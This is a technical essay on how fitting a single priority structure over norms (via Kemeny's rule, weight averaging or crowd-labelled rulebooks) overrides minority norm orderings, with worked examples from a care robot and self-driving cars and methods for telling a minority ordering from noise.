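# Protecting minority norm orderings when one priority structure is fitted to many people

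## Norms, conflicts and the priority structure a machine must learn

A machine that works among people has to follow several rules of conduct at once. A self-driving car should avoid collisions, keep to its lane and reach its destination. A robot in a nursing home should prevent falls and leave residents some say over their own lives. A norm here is a rule of conduct that a machine can check against a course of events. Norms sometimes conflict, so the machine needs a priority structure to determine which one gives way.

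Designers can write a priority structure by hand or infer it from people, called demonstrators, using either their behaviour or their judgments about which of two behaviours is better. Most of the engineering literature treats demonstrators as if they agreed, but often they do not. For example, one nurse may put a patient's safety above the patient's wishes, while another does the reverse. Each person's or group's ranking of the norms is a norm ordering. A method that fits a single priority structure to many orderings must somehow handle those the structure does not match.

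### Norms in temporal logic

Many of the methods express norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, starts from propositions that are true or false at each time step and adds a few operators. For example, G p means that p is true now and at every later step, and F p means that p is true now or at some later step.

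*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives a vacuum-cleaning robot the "always" norm G ¬robotDamaged, which means that the robot is undamaged at every step. An "eventually" norm for the same robot could be F docked, which means that it returns to its charging station at some point. A single step in which the robot is damaged breaks the "always" norm permanently, but no finite delay breaks the "eventually" norm, because the robot may still dock later. Signal temporal logic, a later extension, adds time windows and measured quantities, so a norm can require docking within ten minutes. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, formalises 19 driving objectives, many of them as "always" formulas. The one for pedestrians and cyclists requires that the car's outline never overlap with theirs, and its violation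 score is based on the kinetic energy of the impact.

Two norms conflict when both bind the machine and no available course of events satisfies both. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, handles conflicts badly because a single one implies that everything is obligatory, a result logicians call normative explosion. Telling the machine to maximise the probability of obeying all its norms does not help either, because in a real conflict that probability is zero whatever the machine does, so a harmless failure scores the same as a lethal one. The machine also needs information about which failures are worse.

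Some conflicts between norms can be settled without knowing which norm matters more. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses the example of a patient, Karli, who first forbids an AI agent to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The paper's calculus settles such cases by which statement came later and which is more specific, so the permission becomes an exception to the ban. This is a sensible way to follow one person's changing instructions, but recency and specificity give no basis for settling a disagreement between two people who both mean what they say. The calculus stores each person's norms separately.

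### Costs, strict rankings and rulebooks

Where importance does decide, a priority structure can take the form of numerical costs, a strict ranking or a partial ranking.

Kasenberg and Scheutz use costs. Take a course of events and strike out time steps until the remainder satisfies the norm. The violation cost is the smallest number of steps that one has to strike out, with later steps counting for less: a step t moments ahead counts as γ^t, where γ is 0.99 in their experiments. Each norm i has a weight wᵢ, and the total cost of a course of events τ is

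w₁·Viol₁(τ) + w₂·Viol₂(τ) + … + wₙ·Violₙ(τ).

The robot follows the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. In the example, a cleaning robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people who are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and let no human come to injury (40,000). When it meets a puddle that would damage it, the penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting three steps until the water evaporates and 200 for vacuuming at once, so it waits. When it meets broken glass in a room that a person enters with probability 0.125 at each step, leaving the glass for one step has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up for a penalty of 200. If the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone, it interrupts the call and leaves the glass, because the expected penalty is then only 103.96, almost all of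 it from leaving the floor dirty forever.

The results look reasonable, but they depend heavily on the measure of how bad a violation is. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede in a companion paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), that this measure makes badness depend mainly on how long the violation lasts, which is probably false of real moral norms.

A strict ranking does without the arithmetic. It compares two courses of events on the highest norm first and moves down to the next norm only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before it looks at the second. The technical name is a lexicographic order, and its defining property is that no number of lower violations outweighs a higher one. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, steer a simulated car in nearly this way. Their controller first looks for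 a trajectory that satisfies every rule and, if it finds none, relaxes rules according to their priority. (They reserve the term "priority structure" for this arrangement, in which any two rules are either ranked or exactly equal. The wider sense, which also covers costs and partial rankings, is more useful here.)

Weights and a strict ranking can lead to different actions in ordinary conflicts. Suppose a person on the phone is standing on a mess, and the cleaning robot can either interrupt her for one time step or leave the room dirty for six. With the weights above, the penalty is 5 for the interruption and 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁵, about 5.85, for the dirt, so the robot interrupts. A robot with a strict ranking that puts the phone norm above the cleaning norm would wait, however many steps it took.

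The same weights can also behave like a strict ranking. Endless dirt carries a total penalty of at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is less than the 200 for a single step of damage, so no amount of dirt justifies damage. If γ is raised to 0.999, the penalty for endless dirt rises to as much as 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to keep the floor clean. Whether the weights amount to a ranking thus depends partly on γ, which Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced to keep the sums finite. They call the discounting of future wrongs debatable.

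Chang and colleagues choose weights to imitate a ranking. A rule with m rules below it gets the weight 2^m, so four strictly ranked rules get 8, 4, 2 and 1. Since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, breaking the top rule is always worse than breaking all the others together. This works because each rule counts only once, as broken or unbroken, no matter how long or how badly the car broke it.

One objection to strict rankings is that they give absurd weight to small risks. If human injury ranks strictly above damage to the robot, any chance of injury, however remote, requires the robot to ruin itself on the glass. With the cleaning robot's weights, it accepts that damage only when the probability of injury exceeds about 0.005 per step. Some people will find that threshold sensible and others cold-blooded, so choosing between strict rankings and weights is partly a moral decision as well as a technical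 one.

Both forms require an answer for every pair of norms, whereas a rulebook can leave some pairs unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Their 2019 paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a pre-order on them. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. A pre-order is a relation that is reflexive (every rule ranks at least as high as itself) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). It allows two rules to be incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they are not equal either.

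The order on rules then yields an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When every rule ranks above or below every other, this reduces to the strict ranking.

Censi and colleagues illustrate a partial priority ordering with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. The car can stop behind the obstacle (a), squeeze past it inside the lane (b), or cross the lane boundary on a shorter path (c) or a longer one (d). Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and taking a short path has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping a proper distance from the obstacle rank between them, and neither has priority over the other. The rulebook therefore ranks b, c and d above a, and c above d, but it does not rank b against c or d. Option b becomes the best if someone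 ranks lane-keeping above distance, and c becomes the best if they rank distance above lane-keeping.

Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they leave the implementer free to choose details that the specification's author does not care about. Developers at nuTonomy fill the gaps until the order is complete, and the car plans only with the completed order. (A gap can also serve as an instruction to abstain and ask a human.) Some rankings in a rulebook are too important to count as details. In another of their examples, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, and it hits the object if the rulebook prioritizes avoiding at-fault collisions over avoiding other collisions. They suggest that such priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public discussion. When no such regulation exists, the alternative is data from demonstrators.

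### Inferring the priorities from people

Kasenberg and Scheutz infer norm weights from demonstrations. The designer supplies the norms, and the algorithm looks for the weights that best explain the observed behaviour.

1. For each situation, it collects the actions that the demonstrator took there at least once and treats them as equally likely. This is the observed policy, π_obs.
2. For a candidate set of weights w, it builds a second policy, π_w, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected violation cost). Cheap actions are likely and expensive ones rare, and β sets how sharply.
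3. It measures the gap between the two policies in each situation by their relative entropy, D(π_obs ‖ π_w) = Σ π_obs · log(π_obs / π_w), which is zero when they coincide.
4. It adds up the gaps along the demonstrator's expected path, with the usual discount, and adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the sum.

The method therefore minimises E[Σ γ^t · D(π_obs ‖ π_w)] over weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The test case was a grid of nine cells with one cell to seek and one to avoid, and the paper's own planning algorithm generated the demonstrations. This is a fair first test of whether the method can fit an agent that has such weights, but it is much weaker evidence about people, who may not have them.

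The first step discards frequencies, so an action that the demonstrator took once counts as much as one taken fifty times. This does little harm with one consistent demonstrator. But if someone pooled the behaviour of a hundred people, the algorithm would treat a lone dissenter's action and the action of the other ninety-nine as equally acceptable, and so would treat a lopsided disagreement as indifference. Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote the method for a single demonstrator, so this is more a limit on extending it than a fault in it.

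Other methods start from pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at two behaviours and says which is better. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, attach positive weights to the parts of a temporal logic formula. Each behaviour gets a score for how well it satisfies the formula or how badly it fails, and the weights scale each part's contribution to that score. Because the weights are positive, they can never turn a failing score into a passing one, so the learned structure never ranks a behaviour that breaks the safety specification above one that keeps it, whatever the data contain. Within that limit, the algorithm searches for the weights that reproduce the most recorded comparisons. Earlier versions of the approach used random sampling or gradient descent and could miss the best solution. This paper recasts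 the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that solvers can solve to the true optimum, and tests the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 race data. The optimum is the greatest number of matched comparisons, so when the comparisons come from many people, the objective favours whoever supplied most of them.

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn a partial ranking of goals instead of weights. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates a garden. Its supervisor most prefers that it pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower, and least prefers that it do nothing or pollinate only one kind of flower other than tulips. Two other goals lie in between, pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids, and the supervisor does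 not rank these against each other. A comparison can therefore have three results: one behaviour is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. The algorithm infers both the goals and their partial order from these comparisons. Deciding whether a model of at most a given size fits the data is NP-complete, so no efficient method works for all cases unless P = NP. But Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm recovers the right model whenever the sample is rich enough in a sense they define.

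All this work assumes that one ordering underlies the data. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make this explicit in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, an earlier paper on inferring the formulas themselves, where they allow several demonstrators as long as they all satisfy the same objectives. Rahmani and Fu assume that the sample comes from a single unknown model. If two supervisors gave opposite answers about the same pair of behaviours, no model would be consistent with the sample. The method of Karagulle and colleagues would still return weights, but the weights would not show that there had been a second ordering.

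### A care robot with four norms

The swap distance, also known as the Kendall tau distance, measures how far apart two norm orderings are by counting the pairs of norms they rank in opposite order. It equals the smallest number of swaps of adjacent norms that turns one ordering into the other. Orderings of n norms have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for four norms the distance runs from 0, for identical orderings, to 6, for a complete reversal. Each pair ranked oppositely adds 1 to the distance, whether the conflict between the two norms is trivial or grave.

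Now take a robot that looks after a patient at home and has these norms:

- S, prevent injury: G ¬injured.
- T, answer the family truthfully: G (familyAsks → F truthfulAnswer), so that every question eventually gets a true answer.
- C, keep the patient's confidences: G ¬confidenceRevealed.
- R, respect the patient's refusals: G (refused → ¬carriedOut).

A hundred demonstrators supply the data. Eighty rank the norms S, T, C, R, from most to least important, and the other twenty rank them C, R, S, T. The numbers are invented, but anyone who has worked in care would recognize the conflicts.

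| Pair | A case in which the two norms conflict | The 80 | The 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | A true answer would probably lead an angry relative to attack somebody | S | S |
| S and C | The patient has confided that she is hoarding pills | S | C |
| S and R | She refuses an arm on the stairs and may fall | S | R |
| T and C | Her son asks about a diagnosis that she wants kept secret | T | C |
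| T and R | Her son asks for her blood pressure, and she has refused the measurement | T | R |
| C and R | She will not let the robot move a letter that reveals her secret to a visitor | C | C |

The groups agree on two pairs, S over T and C over R, and disagree on the other four, so the swap distance between them is 4 out of a possible 6. S and T concern the patient's safety and what her family may know, while C and R concern what she has decided for herself. The groups disagree only about which of these two blocks comes first. This pattern makes the ordering of the 20 look more like a considered position than a set of random mistakes, but it does not prove that it is one.

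A single priority structure fitted to the pooled data will usually be identical to the ordering of the 80. A robot that adopts it will act against the ordering of the 20 in four of the six kinds of conflict, including those on the stairs and about the diagnosis. If the robot can have only one priority structure, how should that structure handle the ordering of the 20?

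## How fitting one ordering favours the majority

The usual approach is majority fit, which means choosing the single priority structure that agrees best with the pooled data. This can go badly for the minority even if nobody intends to harm them, because of what "agrees best" means. The details differ between strict rankings and weights.

### Kemeny's rule

For strict rankings, the standard measure of fit comes from a voting rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Take a candidate ordering, add up its swap distances to the orderings of all the demonstrators, and choose the candidate with the smallest total. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, write R(≻) for the share of people who hold the ordering ≻, so that the rule picks the ordering ▷ that minimises

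Σ R(≻) · swap(≻, ▷).

In the care robot example, the ordering of the 80 (S, T, C, R) is at distance 0 from each of them and at distance 4 from each of the 20, so the average distance is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per person. Suppose a compromise moves one contested pair the minority's way, by putting confidences above truthful answers. Each of the 80 is now one swap further away and each of the 20 is one swap closer, so the average rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, to 1.4. Each further step towards the minority adds another 0.6, until the average reaches 3.2 at the minority's own ordering. The average is therefore lowest when the majority's ordering is adopted unchanged.

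Whenever more than half of the people hold one ordering, Kemeny's rule returns that ordering in full, whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99. Let w be the majority's share, and consider any other ordering d swaps away from theirs. Adopting it would move the result d swaps further from each member of the majority. It would move the result at most d swaps closer to anyone else, since changing d pairs cannot reduce a distance by more than d. The average distance therefore rises by at least wd − (1 − w)d = (2w − 1)d, which is positive when w is above one half.

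Lederer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hotel website. A user who asks for a ranking based 60 per cent on price, 30 per cent on reviews and 10 per cent on location would get the ranking by price alone. An ordering with slightly less than half the weight can even end up with its exact reverse as the output. They consider this behaviour desirable in elections and when the aim is to discover a true ranking, but wrong where every input should have some influence. (Their remedy is to square the distances, which belongs with the proportional methods.)

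Real groups are seldom as uniform as the 80 and the 20, and often no ordering has a majority. Kemeny's rule then follows the majority on each pair of norms, provided those majority preferences form a consistent ordering. They can instead form a cycle. If three nurses rank three norms S-T-C, T-C-S and C-S-T, two of them put S above T, two put T above C, and two put C above S. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives several versions of this paradox, which Condorcet described in 1785. When opinions are this mixed, people who lose on one pair tend to win on another. It is more troubling when the same people lose on every contested pair, but the total distance does not distinguish these two situations.

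Engineers who learn from pairwise comparisons often minimise the same quantity as Kemeny's rule, though they rarely mention Kemeny. If every demonstrator judges every pair of norms once, a strict ranking's total swap distance equals the number of judgments it fails to reproduce. The search by Karagulle and colleagues for the weights that match the most comparisons would therefore be Kemeny's rule if it considered only strict rankings and everyone answered equally often. In the example, the majority's ordering matches 520 of the 600 judgments, or about 87 per cent. Nobody in the example made a mistake, but the result looks like a decent fit to slightly noisy data.

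### The assumption of one true ordering

Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification, which shows what a fit of this kind takes for granted. Suppose there is one true ordering, π*, and each demonstrator reports an imperfect copy of it. Under the Mallows model, which *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) uses, the probability that a demonstrator reports the ordering π is

P(π | π*) = e^(−β · d(π, π*)) / Z(β).

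Here d is the swap distance, β sets how accurate people are, and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. All orderings are equally likely if β is 0, and nearly everybody reports the true ordering if β is large.

When n demonstrators err independently, their probabilities multiply, and the likelihood of the whole data set is

e^(−β · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)) / Z(β)ⁿ.

Z(β) is the same for every possible true ordering, so the likelihood is highest for the ordering with the smallest sum of distances, which is Kemeny's choice. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) notes that Peyton Young found this holds at every noise level.

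So the statistical reading of majority fit begins with one true ordering and counts every departure from it as error. In the example, the best-fitting β makes each additional swapped pair about a quarter as likely as the last. With that value, the model expects about 46 of the 100 demonstrators to report the majority's exact ordering and about 0.2 of them to report the minority's. The real numbers are 80 and 20. The model describes these people very badly, but its best estimate of the "true" ordering is still that of the 80, and nothing in the estimate warns the designer. (Comparing expected with actual counts is one way to test for blocs.)

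The derivation also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) states the result for voters with the same fault level, then considers weighting voters by their estimated fault. Weighting is sensible if some people really are careless, but it would reduce the minority's influence further if the designer estimated each person's fault by her average distance from everyone else. In the example, that distance is about 0.8 for a majority member and 3.2 for a minority member, so the 20 would appear four times as unreliable as the 80.

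Describing a voting rule as a maximum-likelihood estimate supports it only as well as the underlying noise model does. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, prove that every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some noise model if the votes need not be independent. They also separate two reasons for holding a vote. People may simply want different things, in which case the aim is a compromise, or some options may really be better than others, in which case each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are better. Their paper concerns estimation, and they give selecting documents as an example where this approach makes good sense. It is less obviously suited to deciding whether a frail woman may refuse an arm on the stairs.

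### Averaging people's weights

If people's priorities are expressed as weights, the designer can average them instead of choosing one person's set. Averaging seems better for minorities because it includes everyone's weights. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018 for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They fitted a vector of weights to each participant and averaged the vectors.

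Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out how much influence this gives a minority. In their model a share α of the population, less than half, has the weight vector θ_D, and everyone else has θ_A. Both vectors have length 1. Each possible outcome is a list of features x, and a person prefers the outcome with the higher score θ · x. The machine uses the direction of the average, αθ_D + (1 − α)θ_A. Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between outcomes point in all directions equally often, and they prove that two weight vectors then agree on a share

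ρ = (π − arccos(θᵢ · θⱼ)) / π

of all choices. The arccosine is the angle between the vectors, so people whose vectors are 90 degrees apart agree half the time.

The minority's share of the disputes follows from the same geometry. It is the angle by which the average turns away from the majority's vector, divided by the whole angle between the groups. Take a minority of 20 per cent at 90 degrees. The average lies 0.8 along the majority's direction and 0.2 along the minority's, so it turns by arctan(0.2/0.8), about 14 degrees, and the minority wins 14/90 of the disputes, or 15.6 per cent. The same calculation at other angles gives:

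| Angle between the groups | Share of choices in dispute | Disputes that the 20% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| 60° | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| 120° | 66.7% | 11.6% |
| 150° | 83.3% | 6.0% |

When the two groups' vectors are averaged, a minority that nearly agrees with the majority wins close to its proportional 20 per cent of the disputes. Its share shrinks as the disagreement grows, because the opposing parts of the two vectors cancel and the larger group has more left over. When the vectors are 180 degrees apart, the minority wins no disputes.

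The lower rows need some care when the features are norm violations. If everyone agrees that each violation is bad and differs only over how bad, all the weights are non-negative, and two people's weight vectors can't be more than 90 degrees apart. Larger angles require people to give some feature weights of opposite sign, as when one group would sacrifice the passengers and another the pedestrians.

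The assumption about directions also matters, and here it makes averaging look fairer to the minority than it is. If the care robot's norms are given the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, following Chang and colleagues, the 80 have S = 8, T = 4, C = 2, R = 1 and the 20 have C = 8, R = 4, S = 2, T = 1. The two vectors are about 62 degrees apart, so the geometric calculation predicts that the 20 will win about 18 per cent of disputes. The averaged weights are S = 6.8, T = 3.4, C = 3.2 and R = 1.6. In a conflict between any two single norms, the robot still does what the 80 want, so the 20 win none of their four contested pairs. They gain only when several norms are on the same side of a conflict. Suppose the patient's son asks for a result that she wants kept secret, and the robot could obtain it only through a measurement she has refused. The 80 would have the robot find out and tell him, since 4 is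 more than 2 + 1. The averaged robot keeps quiet, since 3.2 + 1.6 is more than 3.4. How much averaging concedes to the 20 therefore depends on which conflicts the robot meets.

All this assumes that people report their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also analyse the average as a game in which each group may misreport its weights to pull the result towards its own view. A minority of 20 per cent can turn the average by at most arcsin(0.2/0.8), about 14.5 degrees, away from what the majority reports. The majority can always cancel this pull by exaggerating in the opposite direction, which makes the average equal its true vector. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of definite reports that neither group could improve by changing its own. Such an equilibrium does not always exist, but with a 20 per cent minority it exists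 whenever the groups are less than about 165.5 degrees apart, which covers every case in the table.

This seems more relevant to public consultations than to paid annotation. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not collude, but they do need to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, and they must care enough to exaggerate. An annotator who is clicking through videos probably does neither. The result for honest reports is thus the more useful one for most training data, and it is bad enough. Replacing the mean of each weight with its median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. (They also discuss drawing one person's preferences by lot, which is proportional on average.)

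Training one model on everyone's data instead of using separate vectors does not obviously help. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a test on the Moral Machine data that used a preference model for each country and, for comparison, a single model fitted to the combined data. On choices with high disagreement, the single model performed much like approval voting in which each voter approves only their favourite option. The paper's interpretation is that the single model leans towards plurality and majority opinions.

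Averaging is still proposed for high-stakes decisions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of different ways to allocate donor hearts. They inferred each person's weights on six goals and optimised a policy for the mean. They call the mean one of many possible methods and argue that it maximises the respondents' average welfare, as measured by their own weights. This is correct if everyone's weights are on a common scale, which the method has to impose.

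Their figures also show that a mean can hide disagreement. The transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are hard to match with a donor, received a mean weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, at least one respondent must have given this goal about a third or more of their total weight, while many others gave it very little. The optimised policy uses the mean of 0.10, which may not match any respondent's view.

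### One label for each pair of drives

The clearest example of majority fit applied to a priority structure comes from self-driving cars. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a rulebook that experts had written by hand matches what people consider reasonable driving. They simulated several ways to drive through each of 92 traffic scenarios, then showed annotators two videos of the same scenario at a time and asked them to pick the more reasonable drive. Sixty-five annotators made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. They were experienced Mechanical Turk workers who reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and passed a test on easy pairs.

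Helou and colleagues then reduced the judgments on each pair of drives to a single label. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every drive a score and uses the scores of two drives to calculate the probability that one is preferred to the other. They treated the drive with the higher score as the correct answer, and compared the rulebook with several machine-learning models by how often each one chose it.

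They also report how divided the annotators were, using the measure a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who preferred each drive. An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1. An 80/20 split gives 0.6. Converted into the size of the outvoted group, their counts are:

| Annotators in the outvoted group | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 180 | 10.7% |
| 30–40% | 146 | 8.7% |
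| 20–30% | 325 | 19.3% |
| 10–20% | 268 | 15.9% |
| Under 10% | 763 | 45.4% |

On 651 pairs (39 per cent), at least a fifth of the annotators preferred the other drive, but the labels don't distinguish these pairs from unanimous ones.

Of the information lost, the size of the split is the easiest to restore, and some of it survives anyway. The trained models were less confident on the pairs that had divided the annotators (the correlation was 0.73 for the best model, a random forest), even though they had seen only the labels. The labels keep no record of who was on which side, so two different patterns of dissent can produce the same labels. If the same dozen people always preferred the drive that gave pedestrians more room, that would be evidence of a different norm ordering. If a different dozen dissented each time, slips or indifference would be a better explanation.

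One of the published examples shows the difficulty. The car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred that it hit the vehicle. Perhaps the other five had an unusual ordering. But Helou and colleagues concede that the simulator did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so perhaps the five did not see it. The label cannot help to decide. (Nor does a pooled fit always follow the majority in the individual case: the random forest, trained on such labels, chose to hit the pedestrian.)

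Among annotators who judged at least ten different pairs, the median agreement with the labels was 84.1 per cent, so half of them disagreed with the label on about one pair in six or more. In the care robot example, all the dissent comes from one uniform group, but disagreement among the drivers was spread widely. This suggests a good deal of noise, or many small differences of opinion, more than one compact bloc. The median cannot rule out a bloc, however, because it would be the same no matter how often the least conforming annotators disagreed with the labels.

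Helou and colleagues write that "there is no objectively best way to drive", and give this as one reason for asking several people about each pair. Yet they call the labels ground truth and measure both annotators and models against them. By that standard, a person who consistently holds a minority ordering counts as a poor annotator. This shortcut is reasonable for their purpose, which was to check whether a rulebook is roughly right, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whose ordering the car should follow.

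### The case for following the majority

There is still a serious case for majority fit, and its oldest part is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of n people independently finds the right one with probability p, which is greater than one half. For odd n, Grossi gives the probability that the majority is right as

Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

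where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h people out of n. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. As n grows, the probability approaches 1.

The theorem makes a vote of 80 to 20 look overwhelming. With p at 0.6, such a vote is (0.6/0.4)^(80−20), or about 37 billion, times as likely if the 80 are right as if the 20 are. If this ratio could be taken at face value, protecting the minority's ordering would be perverse, because patients would fall on the stairs for the sake of an error.

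But the odds of 37 billion to one depend almost entirely on the nurses' opinions being independent. Suppose the 80 nurses trained at four schools and the 20 at a fifth, and each nurse repeats what her school taught. There are then five independent opinions, and the odds drop to (0.6/0.4)³, about 3.4 to one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but do better than small groups. Their later chapter, *Jury Theorems*, adds that independence and competence are in tension. Annotators can also share a cause of error. If a collision is not visible in a video, no viewer will see it, however many are recruited.

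The other premise is that each person's probability of being right, p, is above one half. If p is below one half, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. One can test people on factual questions with known answers, but a norm ordering has no such answer key. Scoring people by their agreement with the majority assumes that the majority is right, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

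There may also be no single right answer to find. The conflict on the stairs raises a factual question, how likely the patient is to fall without help, and the designer should pool everyone's estimates of that. It also raises the question of whether the patient may take that risk. A nurse who sides with the patient may agree exactly with her colleagues about how large the risk is. When demonstrators say only which of two behaviours is better, their answers mix the two questions, and applying the jury theorem to those answers extends it from facts to values without any argument that it holds for values. Even someone who believes in moral truth can object to this, because the existence of a right answer gives no reason to think that most nurses are likely to find it.

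A different defence relies on fairness and does not assume there is a right answer. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never drops a winning option because it gained support. This is a strong argument about a single decision, but a priority structure settles many at once, and the same 20 people lose all four on which the groups differ. They had an equal vote every time, yet the robot would behave the same if none of them had voted. Grossi asks students in one exercise whether plurality would be a fair way to settle a long series of two-way choices, and invites them to design something fairer if they think it isn't.

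Predictability is another advantage, but it is mainly a reason to have one ordering and only a weak reason to choose the majority's. Helou and colleagues like their rulebook partly because anyone can see why it ranks one drive above another. Similarly, a family could learn either the majority's or the minority's ordering for a care robot in a minute and know what to expect. The majority's is more predictable only in that more families would guess it without being told.

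Finally, Kemeny's rule resists outliers, and Lederer and colleagues compare it to a median. If three pranksters among the hundred rank the norms backwards, the output does not change, whereas averaged weights would shift a little. This is useful with crowdsourced data. But the 20 nurses also have no effect on the output, because neither they nor the pranksters are a majority. A designer who wants to disregard the pranksters and take the nurses into account needs a way to tell them apart that does not depend on the size of each group.

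## Telling a minority ordering from noise

Counting heads cannot separate twenty conscientious nurses from twenty careless ones. A designer needs to know why their answers differ from the fitted priority structure. Suppose the patient refuses an arm on the stairs. Most nurses want the robot to steady her anyway, and one wants it to respect her refusal. There are four likely explanations for the dissenting answer:

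- Error: the nurse was tired, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Her answer is noise, a departure from her own considered ordering.
- A different reading of the situation: she thinks a patient who is holding the rail will probably not fall. She may rank safety above refusals, as her colleagues do, and see little danger here.
- A missing context variable: she has in mind a patient who has refused help every day for a year without falling. Her answer depends on that history, and the model has no place for it.
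- A different norm ordering: she agrees with her colleagues about the risk and the circumstances, and thinks that the refusal comes first.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what a follow-up will find:

| Explanation | Asking again | Changing the case | Asking for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | She often changes her answer | Her dissent follows no pattern | She withdraws the answer |
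| Different reading | She repeats it until someone spells out the facts | Her dissent disappears when the risk is plain | She gives an estimate or a fact |
| Missing context variable | She repeats it if the circumstances are the same | Her colleagues change their answers too | She names the circumstance |
| Different norm ordering | She repeats it | She takes the same side whenever the same two norms conflict | She accepts the facts and appeals to a norm |

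Each explanation also calls for a different remedy. A designer can average out errors, pool people's estimates of the risk, and add a missing variable to the model. Only a different norm ordering raises the question of whose priorities the robot should follow. In practice the explanations overlap, since a nurse with an unusual ordering also makes errors when tired.

### Why totals are not enough

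Suppose that 80 per cent of the answers favour steadying the patient. Every nurse may believe in steadying her but answer wrongly one time in five, or a fifth of the nurses may always disagree. Both would produce an 80/20 split, so collecting more answers would measure the split more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when answers are anonymous and everyone has to pick a side, no statistical test can determine what caused the overall split in answers. Any test for distinguishing two populations with the same split but different causes will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a more extreme case, in which a population that holds every possible ordering in equal numbers produces the same comparisons as a population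 with no preferences at all.

The way out is to put the same question to the same person twice. If everyone errs a fifth of the time, one nurse's two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is also how often two different nurses will disagree. If a fifth of the nurses always dissent, two different nurses still disagree 32 per cent of the time, but no nurse ever contradicts herself. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures persistent disagreement. Code each answer as +1 or −1, and let τ be the variance between people's average answers. Then

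(disagreement between people) − (disagreement within a person) = τ/2.

In the example, τ/2 is 0 if everybody errs and 0.32 if there is a fixed minority. A few people are enough to tell these two explanations apart. If everybody errs, the probability that ten nurses each give the same answer twice is only 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 per cent.

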